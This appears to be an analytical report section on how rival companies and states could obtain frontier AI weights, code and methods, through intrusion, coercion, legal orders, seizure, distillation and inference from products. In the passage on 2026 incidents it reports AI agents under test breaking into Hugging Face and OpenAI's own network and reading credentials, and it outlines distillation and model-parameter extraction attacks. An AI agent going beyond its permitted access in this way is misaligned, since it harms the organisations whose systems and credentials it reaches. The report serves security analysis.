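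The experiments behind the compression figures are less conclusive than the headline range suggests. The sixteenfold result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, which lost only 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters was compressed less but also repaired much less afterwards, and it scored 48.5 per cent on the same test, compared with about 70 per cent before compression. The researchers found signs that larger models compress more easily and suggest that one with 70 billion parameters might shrink 160-fold, but they did not show that a model of that size still works well after compression.

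The paper also assumes that the attacker has already broken into the server and can read the weights unencrypted, so it concerns only the final step of an intrusion. The thief has to compress the weights on the victim's own machines before sending them out, which could attract attention. On balance, the paper is good evidence that a defender should not count on the full size of a weight file to slow a theft, but weaker evidence that anyone could steal a leading model in ten days.

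Ordinary intrusions last long enough for the faster of these transfers. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported that in the cases it investigated in 2024, the median time between break-in and discovery was 11 days. That is more than enough time to copy a terabyte at 10 megabytes a second, but an intruder taking one gigabyte a day would get only about 1 per cent of the uncompressed file. A careful spy would probably have longer than 11 days, because the median leaves out intrusions that nobody found and includes extortion cases in which the attackers announced themselves.

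Limits on outgoing data do not protect source code. Even the one-gigabyte daily limit would delay the theft of a two-megabyte training pipeline by only about three minutes, and a written description of an insight would take less than a second to send. A company that relies on the volume of outgoing data to reveal a theft therefore protects very little besides its weights.

### The public record of attacks on AI companies

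In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Executives told the staff that April and also told the board, but they did not inform the FBI or the public, which learned of the break-in from the *Times* fifteen months later. No customer data had been stolen, and the executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

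This is the clearest known case of an outsider obtaining a leading developer's technical secrets, and it involved neither weights nor code. Researchers had written freely to one another about some of the company's insights, and those messages were much easier to reach than its models. How much the hacker learned from them is unknown.

Later incidents have come closer to the code. In September 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI during security testing and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Such tests are useful evidence because testers, unlike spies, report what they reached. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had also broken into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own network, taking private code and reading stored credentials,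 as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Current and former US officials describe AI companies as prime targets for foreign spies. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, told the committee that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat. Yet Defense One's account of the hearing, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), mentions no specific break-in at an AI company.

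Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, written testimony to the same committee, argues that AI companies face states "with capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match". It opens with an imagined war over Taiwan in which China uses a model stolen from an American company. Its real examples are Linwei Ding's theft from Google and the copying of models through their public interfaces, and neither is a theft of weights by hackers. The testimony is good evidence that foreign services have a motive and the means, but it doesn't show that any of them has succeeded. Former officials could not have described a classified case in public even if they knew of one.

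According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nobody seems to have confirmed one in the year since. The leaks of LLaMA and of Mistral's model do not contradict this, since both apparently came from people who had received the files legitimately.

### Defences that held, or thefts that nobody saw

The companies' defences may have worked, since weights are easier to guard than code or insights. If a criminal or an activist had stolen the weights of a leading closed model, the files would probably have turned up for sale or on a message board by now. Lapsus$ and the Shadow Brokers both published what they took. A competitor that offered a stolen model to customers would risk having it recognised, as users recognised Mistral's leaked model from the way it answered. American officials accuse Chinese companies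 of using tens of thousands of accounts to learn from the answers of American models, which the companies would have little reason to do if they already had the weights.

The argument from the Chinese companies' behaviour has two weaknesses. An intelligence service that had stolen a model might keep it for its own use rather than risk exposure by giving it to a commercial developer. Stolen weights also go out of date within months, so a company might still need to copy a newer model from the outside even if its government had stolen an earlier one.

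The other possibility is that somebody has stolen weights without the public learning of it. The NSA and the CIA seem to have understood the extent of their losses only when someone published the files, and Stuxnet was discovered through a faulty computer. A service that steals a model in order to use it has good reason to keep the theft secret. The victim may also want to keep it secret, as OpenAI's silence in 2023 illustrates. Many of the experts RAND consulted knew of state attacks that had not become public.

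The lack of reported thefts is more reassuring if successful thefts usually become public. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. If nine in ten such thefts would be public by now, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 9 per cent. If only one in five would be public, it should fall only to about 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the lower rate of disclosure seems closer to the truth for a capable state.

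So the absence of a confirmed theft is fairly good evidence that AI companies have kept their weights from thieves who want money or attention, but poor evidence that they have kept them from governments. It is hardly evidence at all that they have kept their code and insights secret, because the *International AI Safety Report*'s statement covers only weights, and a hacker is known to have taken some of OpenAI's design details.

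The public record of break-ins may become slightly more informative, though only about attacks that companies detect. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and American rules require a listed company to disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, unless the attorney general allows a delay on security grounds.

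## Acquisition by threats, legal orders and force

Someone who uses coercion, meaning threats, legal compulsion or force, can put pressure on the people who are authorized to open a company's systems. Unlike a hacker, they don't need to defeat or bypass the access controls. A frightened engineer enters the correct password, or staff carry out an order that the company's lawyers have told them to obey, and the system grants access as designed. Better encryption doesn't help, because the person under pressure can decrypt the file. Monitoring software may detect an unusual copy, but it can't determine whether the copying was forced. Loyalty might have stopped the employees who took secrets by choice, but it is little protection when an employee's child is in danger.

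### Threats against people with access

RAND considers extortion possible even for weak attackers, since a petty criminal can find out where an employee lives and threaten to stab them. A government can threaten an employee with prison or target their relatives. An attacker with no leverage over an employee can gain it by persuading them to copy a single unimportant file, then threatening to report them for it unless they copy more.

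The clearest recent evidence that attackers can force out a secret comes from cryptocurrency. A private key is a long secret number that lets anyone who has it move a holding of Bitcoin within minutes, without asking a bank. In January 2025 kidnappers in central France seized David Balland and his partner. Balland is a co-founder of Ledger, a company that makes devices for storing these keys. The kidnappers cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency from another co-founder. Police freed Balland the next day and his partner the day after. By then the kidnappers had received part of the ransom, most of which the authorities froze.

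In May 2025, kidnappers held a cryptocurrency entrepreneur's father near Paris and cut off one of his fingers. New York prosecutors charged two men with holding an Italian visitor in a Manhattan townhouse for more than two weeks and torturing him for his Bitcoin password. Both men pleaded not guilty. Jameson Lopp, a security engineer who keeps a public list of physical attacks on cryptocurrency owners, has recorded dozens for 2025 alone.

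None of these attackers had to break any cryptography. Ledger's devices are hard to hack, which may be one reason criminals go after their owners.

AI secrets are less attractive than Bitcoin to ordinary criminals, because a kidnapper can spend Bitcoin at once but would have to find a buyer for model weights. An intelligence service would not need a buyer. The damage would also be harder to undo, because nobody can freeze a copied file the way the French authorities could freeze a ransom. And AI researchers are easy to find, because they sign papers and list their employers online.

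Governments can pressure people through relatives who live under their control. According to American prosecutors, agents working for China flew a former official's elderly father to New Jersey in 2017 to press his son to return home. The agents wanted the son to return, not to hand over secrets, but the same pressure could work on an engineer. RAND cites an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy for it by threatening to kill their families. No comparable case at an AI company seems to have become public, though a victim would have good reason to keep quiet.

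Travel exposes people to milder pressure. In 2017 American border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, a US citizen and an engineer at a NASA laboratory, when he returned from Chile. They pressed him to let them search his work phone, and he unlocked it. A foreign visitor with an AI company's laptop would be in a weaker position to refuse.

### Requiring several people to approve

A company can make each employee less useful to an extortionist by requiring several people to approve anything dangerous, such as copying a complete set of weights. Armed forces have long used the same kind of rule for nuclear weapons, so that no single officer can launch one.

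For digital secrets, mathematics can enforce the rule. In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key among several people. If any two of five people should be able to unlock a file, the owner draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the height of the secret number and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can use their points to find the line and therefore the secret, but one person cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. The owner uses a parabola to require three people, and a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 to require *k* people. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single point gives no information even about the secret's size.

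Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of forcing any given person to cooperate before anybody notices. If one person holds the key, the attacker succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If the system needs three people out of five, an attacker who tries all five succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Requiring three people also gives colleagues more time to notice that somebody is missing or behaving oddly, especially if the company adds a compulsory delay before the copying starts.

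These figures hold only if each person resists independently of the others, which often won't be the case. Balland's kidnappers hurt one founder to make another pay. Colleagues asked to approve a transfer to save a friend's life may well agree, and few people would want them to refuse. The figures also don't apply if police can arrest all five at once, which they can't if some live abroad. A government can also go to the directors, who can order the staff to change the rule. An attacker may need only the administrator who can switch off the approval software.

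The rule is least effective for algorithmic insights. A company can split a key into five shares, but an engineer who understands a training method can explain all of it. If twenty people know the method and the attacker again has a one-in-ten chance with each, the chance that at least one complies is about 88 per cent. This assumes the attacker can keep trying after a failure without raising the alarm, which is unlikely with violence but more plausible with quiet threats. Compartmentalisation means fewer people know enough to be worth threatening, but it also makes it harder for staff to work together.

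### Pressure from investors and markets

An attacker can put pressure on a whole company without threatening its staff. RAND describes how an attacker could make an investment or grant that looks innocent, wait for the company to depend on it, and then use it to demand access. The investor might instead just recommend a partnership or a piece of software that gives outsiders a legitimate way in, and the company's managers may never realise what they have agreed to.

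Governments can also demand to see code in exchange for access to their markets. Russian agencies have required Western companies to let them inspect the source code of security products before approving them for sale. Cisco, IBM and SAP allowed inspections, while Symantec decided to stop allowing them. Companies usually held these reviews in supervised rooms so that inspectors could not take copies. That is a reasonable precaution for a program with millions of lines, but it would do little to protect a training method that a reviewer could remember.

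The United States used its market in a similar way against ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In 2024 Congress told the company to sell the app's American business or lose access to the country. China had already placed recommendation algorithms like TikTok's under export control, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. A company can resist pressure from one powerful government more easily when another wants the secret to stay where it is. In a deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance reportedly licensed the algorithm to a new American-controlled company but kept ownership of it.

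### What governments have ordered companies to do

Legal orders differ in what they require of a company. Compelled use means providing the model for purposes the company objects to, though it can keep the weights and code. Compelled access means opening particular data to the government or building a way in. Surrender means handing over the weights, the source code or a key, after which the government may not need the company.

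The dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic was about how the department could use the company's model, Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

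The department did not demand the weights or source code, and it hardly needed them for its purposes, because Claude was already running on systems that the department and its contractors used. Anthropic could not see what officials asked the model, and it could not alter the model or shut it down once they had deployed it. The two bans were contract terms, and no technical mechanism enforced them.

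On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic's public statement described the second threat as a way to force it to remove its safeguards. It also called the two threats contradictory because they implied that the company was both dangerous and indispensable.

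The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fulfil them ahead of other work. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act's reach would depend on what the government demanded, and that its ambiguities helped both sides. An order to supply the existing model on new terms would be close to an ordinary compulsory contract. An order to train a version that no longer refused certain tasks would make engineers build something the company did not sell, and the Act's regulations generally let suppliers reject orders for products they do not supply. Anthropic would have kept the model's weights under either order.

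Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. Lawfare reported that the government had by then apparently dropped the idea of using the Act. On 27 February, President Trump instead told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Taken literally, that would have included the cloud providers whose computers Anthropic relies on. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

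Courts have since disagreed about whether the government could punish the company in this way. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views. The court noted that a senior official had told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth signed the designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That case concerned a designation under a different law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed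 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

In October the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Claude, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese report based on the BBC's. The military had missed its August deadline because Claude was so deeply built into its systems, and it used the model in operations against Iran until early October. Anthropic kept its two conditions but lost the customer. It could refuse because it had independent courts to turn to and enough other business to survive, and the government could accept the refusal because it had other suppliers. The threat of compulsion might have lasted longer if the military had badly wanted a model that only one company had.

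In January 2025 the British Home Office secretly used the Investigatory Powers Act to order Apple to give it access to backups protected by an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection, reportedly for users anywhere in the world. Only the user's own devices hold the keys to these backups, so Apple could not comply without weakening the product. It withdrew the feature from Britain in February and challenged the order. In August the American director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October the Home Office had reportedly issued a new order limited to British users.

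Apple could truthfully say that it was unable to read the backups, but an AI developer cannot claim to lack access to its own model's weights, because it needs them to run the model for customers and to keep improving it.

In the summer of 2013 the US government forced Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas, to surrender its private encryption keys. The FBI wanted information about one user, later confirmed to be Edward Snowden. After a dispute over how Lavabit would provide it, the government obtained a warrant for the keys, which protected the traffic of all the service's roughly 400,000 users. The owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied them as eleven pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day for contempt until he produced a usable electronic copy. He did so after two days, then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, mainly because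 Levison had not raised his legal objections in time. It did not settle whether the government may demand such keys.

Lavabit is the closest of these cases to an order for model weights. Its encryption keys were a small secret that gave access to all its users' traffic, and the owner handed them over within days of the fines starting. He also closed the service, which made the keys much less useful because there was no new traffic to decrypt. An AI company could not protect its weights this way, because they would still work after it shut down.

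American officials have raised the possibility of taking source code. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would help it unlock an attacker's iPhone. When Apple objected to the work involved, the Justice Department suggested in a footnote that Apple might prefer to hand over its source code and signing key so that the government could write the software itself. The FBI soon found another way into the phone, and no court ruled on the suggestion.

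Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, places a general duty on organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. American officials often cite these articles as proof that a Chinese company would have to hand over whatever it was asked for. Lawyers engaged by the telecoms company Huawei argued that the law did not authorise the state to make manufacturers plant back doors in their equipment. Some scholars of Chinese law think the wording matters little, because a company would have no practical way to refuse the security services.

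That last view seems the most useful for judging how safe a secret is. A company's protection depends less on the text of a statute than on whether it can challenge an order before a judge who might rule against the government, and whether it can disclose the order. Apple and Anthropic could do both, although Apple at first had to keep silent. No order to hand over AI weights or code under the Chinese law is publicly known, but the law requires secrecy, so this is weak evidence that there have been none.

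### Whether a company should be able to refuse

Many people would not count a lawful order from an elected government as a security failure. Hegseth held that elected leaders should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. The appeals court in Washington similarly held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's job.

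Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about the law, "all lawful uses" could include uses that no legislature considered. A supporter of the department could reply that Congress should change the law instead of leaving the matter to a supplier's contract. Even the California court, which found against the government on most points, said that the department was free to choose another supplier.

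The disagreement affects how people judge a company's defences. A system that no single official can force open will block proper court orders as well as abusive ones, since software can't distinguish between them. People who mainly fear theft or a government's abuse of power will want such a system, while those who mainly fear an unaccountable company will want one that can be opened on a judge's order, with a record of who asked and why.

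### Taking the building

Attackers can also use force against the place where the secret is stored. RAND cites robbers who broke into a data centre in Chicago, overpowered the guard and stole servers, in the site's fourth break-in in two years. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

An AI company can prepare for an armed seizure by encrypting its weights and storing the keys in special hardware. Staff with a few minutes' warning could then delete the keys and leave the soldiers with unreadable files. But a running model has to be decrypted somewhere, and RAND lists ways to attack the hardware itself, including freezing a computer's memory with liquid nitrogen so that the keys remain there long enough for someone to read them. RAND thinks only large organisations are likely to have these skills, but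 an army in control of the building could call in people who have them. It could also detain the staff, who know where the backups are.

The largest seizure of technical knowledge in modern history followed the defeat of Germany in 1945. American forces shipped home parts for about a hundred V-2s, the first long-range ballistic missiles, along with tonnes of documents that German engineers had hidden in a mine. They eventually brought some 1,600 German specialists to the United States. Many went willingly, including the rocket designer Wernher von Braun, who had arranged to surrender to the Americans. The Soviet Union relied more on force. Early on 22 October 1946, its troops woke more than 2,000 specialists and put them on trains with their families and the contents of their workshops.

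The Soviet operation produced results fairly quickly. Soviet and German engineers launched a V-2 in October 1947, and the Soviet copy, the R-1, flew successfully a year later. But the authorities kept many of the German rocket engineers on an island in a lake, away from the main Soviet programme, and sent most of them home in the early 1950s. Some factory equipment taken from elsewhere in Germany rusted beside the railway because nobody had planned where to install it.

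The American and Soviet rocket programs are a poor test of whether willing experts are more useful than captive ones, because the Americans had already taken most of the leading German designers. Von Braun's team went on to build the rocket that took Americans to the Moon, but the Soviet Union, whose own engineers had learned what they needed from the V-2, put the first satellite into orbit. Occupation let both countries collect machines, papers and people together, which a spy can rarely do. Having all three helped them acquire the tacit knowledge that drawings and stolen files don't contain.

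### What coercion costs the person who uses it

Force is rarer than theft because of its drawbacks. RAND expects a military takeover to provoke significant retaliation, and notes that even a small armed team is easier to trace than a hacker because its members need training and equipment. An army that seized an AI company's data centre on foreign soil would start a war over something that might be out of date within a year. The owner would also know at once what it had lost, and could warn others or change any passwords and keys that were still useful.

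Legal pressure can become public too. The British order to Apple was secret, but newspapers reported it within weeks, and the press reported Anthropic's negotiations before the deadline. Extortion of a single employee is the form of coercion most likely to stay hidden, because both sides want to keep it secret. It backfires if the employee goes to the police, but an attacker who has posed as someone else may lose little.

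People under duress may also work slowly, leave out an important step or give a wrong answer that takes months to discover. This protects insights better than it protects weights. The recipient can test weights the same day by running the model, but may discover that an account of a training method is false only after paying for a failed training run.

These difficulties and risks are greatest for foreign attackers. A state acting against a company on its own territory does not have to cross a border and is unlikely to face military retaliation from another country. It can summon the directors, search the offices, detain the staff and give orders to the electricity and cloud suppliers. RAND acknowledges that its analysis understates this danger, so meeting even its highest security level should not reassure a company that fears its own government.

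The strongest defences against foreign spies may increase a company's exposure to coercion by its own government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that protecting insights at the two highest levels may require help from national security authorities, including vetting staff to government standards. Through vetting, the government learns who the researchers are, where their families live and what they have to hide.

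## Obtaining the capability without stealing the code

An AI company could prevent its files from being stolen or seized by force and still lose its lead. A rival may be able to train its own model on the answers the company's product gives, or work out the company's method for itself, often with help from what the product reveals.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Large AI developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. A rival can do it with a model it doesn't own, because it needs only that model's answers.

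The rival starts with questions that require the abilities it wants, such as several thousand programming problems. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies, preferably with the steps as well as the answer. Then it discards the bad replies, for instance by running the code to see whether it works, and trains the student to reproduce the rest one word at a time.

At each point in a saved answer, the student assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gives the teacher's word a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is 2.3 for a probability of 10 per cent and 0.7 for 50 per cent. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. A company distilling its own model can also compare the full lists of probabilities, which include those the teacher gave to words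 it didn't choose. Outsiders usually see only the chosen words, so they learn less from each answer.

A project to train one AI model on another's answers can start with very few of them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

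The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes itself. It scores them against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude in this way. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so a student trained like this is not limited to imitating its teacher.

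### How much the student learns

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a test of how well smaller models could learn from its own R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning without R1's examples, it solved 47 per cent.

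The small model improved much more by copying the teacher than by practice alone, though it didn't quite reach the teacher's level. However, DeepSeek could read all of R1's reasoning, while OpenAI and Anthropic try to hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

Distillation does not give the student model its teacher's weights, source code or development method. The rival needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too heavily could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

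Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that models built this way rest on "fragile foundations" because American companies will get better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But a student model keeps what it has learned after the teacher model's owner closes the account. Better blocking would therefore hold back the rival's next model without degrading the one it already has.

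The teacher's safeguards don't carry over either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that a student can pick up dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with nearly everything. The report gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If the effect is large, a company can't prevent a dangerous skill from spreading just by refusing to answer questions about it.

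Unlike stolen weights, distillation gives a rival only an imperfect copy of some abilities, but the rival can repeat it with every release. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer can avoid this by not selling its best model, but it then gives up the revenue from public sales. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use.

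### The accusations of September 2026

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and said it had considerably shortened development and reduced its cost.

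The American developers don't offer their models in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers that disguise where a request comes from. Anthropic says these resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. It also published counts of the Claude traffic it attributes to Chinese companies. The daily averages below assume that the campaigns it dates from May to July lasted all three months.

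| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

In February, Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined, through about 24,000 accounts. Only 150,000 of these came from DeepSeek. Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many to DeepSeek for two weeks in July, though some of that increase may come from better detection.

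An exchange also doesn't always produce a new training example. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own models' work, and kept at least some of them for training. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba had Claude help build its training systems, which is ordinary engineering assistance rather than distillation. The counts are good evidence that Chinese developers relied heavily on Claude, but they don't measure how much any Chinese model improved as a result.

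The agencies' advisory is less reliable about which models DeepSeek used. It lists twelve American models from which DeepSeek supposedly drew material to train R1 and V3, the model on which R1 was built. At least eight of the twelve, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they cannot explain how DeepSeek made the original R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek issued later that year. But they date the extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and three of the listed models did not exist until after that.

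### How much of China's progress this explains

Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. A company that buys access with a stolen payment card commits a crime, but it could train an identical model on answers bought with its own money.

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property, but made no specific promises. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had already denied the American accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who called the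 accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying transcripts of Claude conversations. Anthropic also has an interest, since it competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on selling them chips.

Some prominent American developers also run their products on Chinese models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). Anyone could download those models for free, so nobody needed a false identity to get them, but the example shows that Chinese developers make models worth borrowing.

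An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security is closer to the official's view, citing OpenAI's statement to a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect answers from its models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) is more cautious, calling the influence of distillation "plausibly significant" and listing it with smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers as a source of American help.

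The best way to measure how much distillation contributed would be to train the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models. Only the Chinese companies could do that, and they have no reason to publish the result. For now, the evidence best fits the view that distillation is one substantial cause of their models' capability among several. That would explain why the companies go to such trouble to get access to American models, and it is consistent with the work they plainly did themselves, such as the method behind R1.

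### What a product reveals about how it was made

A rival can learn from a product without training on its answers. Anyone can measure how fast a model responds, what it costs and where it fails, and engineers can often guess at the design from those measurements.

Outsiders can sometimes do better than guess. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues worked out the internal width of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. At its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers, where *h* is the width, by a fixed table to get a score for each of the tens of thousands of words in its vocabulary. The scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent ways, and an outsider who collects enough sets of them can find *h* with standard algebra. For two older models the researchers also recovered the whole table, up to a change of coordinates,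 for less than $20. The table is a small part of a model, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack.

Most products reveal less than this about their design, but every working product shows that it can be built. Suppose a company can think of twenty ways to build something and only one works. If it tries them in random order, it will need ten or eleven attempts on average. If a rival's product lets it rule out sixteen, it will need two or three. The rival's product also makes it easier to get funding. A manager who would not fund an idea with a 5 per cent chance of success may well fund it at 50 per cent. The first atomic bombs similarly showed governments that such weapons could be built.

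OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning and showed that the model's accuracy rose with more training and with more computing time per answer. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's raw chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the debut of OpenAI's o1. R1 roughly matched the full version of o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek published both the weights and a paper on the method. It had shown a preview in November, ten weeks after the debut. Alibaba previewed a reasoning model later that month, Google released an experimental one in December, and Moonshot announced its own on the same day as R1.

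DeepSeek's method was simpler than many outsiders had expected. It gave a model problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded it for correct answers. One version, trained at this stage without worked examples to imitate, raised its score on the same school competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Some clues from o1's behaviour had led researchers in the wrong direction. Many people had guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, but DeepSeek tried that and reported that it had not worked, which helped others avoid repeating the experiment.

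Distillation is unlikely to be the main explanation for this advance. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, which a copier would most have wanted, and o1 is not among the twelve models that the agencies list as DeepSeek's sources. DeepSeek may still have had some help from American models, since it acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's secret lasted longer than 130 days, because that count starts at o1's release. Reuters had reported on a reasoning project at OpenAI, called Q*, in November 2023. If that work led to o1, OpenAI's lead lasted at least fourteen months, including about ten before rivals could try the product. The example is famous because a rival caught up so quickly. Techniques that nobody has matched attract less attention, and some may never become public.

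### Two companies find weaknesses in cryptography

A company that hides both its method and its results gives rivals much less to go on, but they may still make the same discovery. The cryptographic findings that the US government warned about in December 2026 are a recent example. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

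The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so anyone with enough ability can look for them without access to either company's computers. Academics did something similar in the 1970s when they reinvented a kind of encryption that British intelligence was keeping secret. The companies reported their findings to the government and restricted access to them. They have not published their methods, the names of the affected algorithms or the exact dates of discovery.

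If "recent months" covers both discoveries, the first company had this kind of knowledge to itself for months at most. Both companies had strong models and skilled researchers, and that seems to have been enough. Better security at the first company would not have prevented the second discovery. On this evidence, it would be unwise to assume that a method that depends mainly on having a very good model will stay exclusive for years once several companies have such models.

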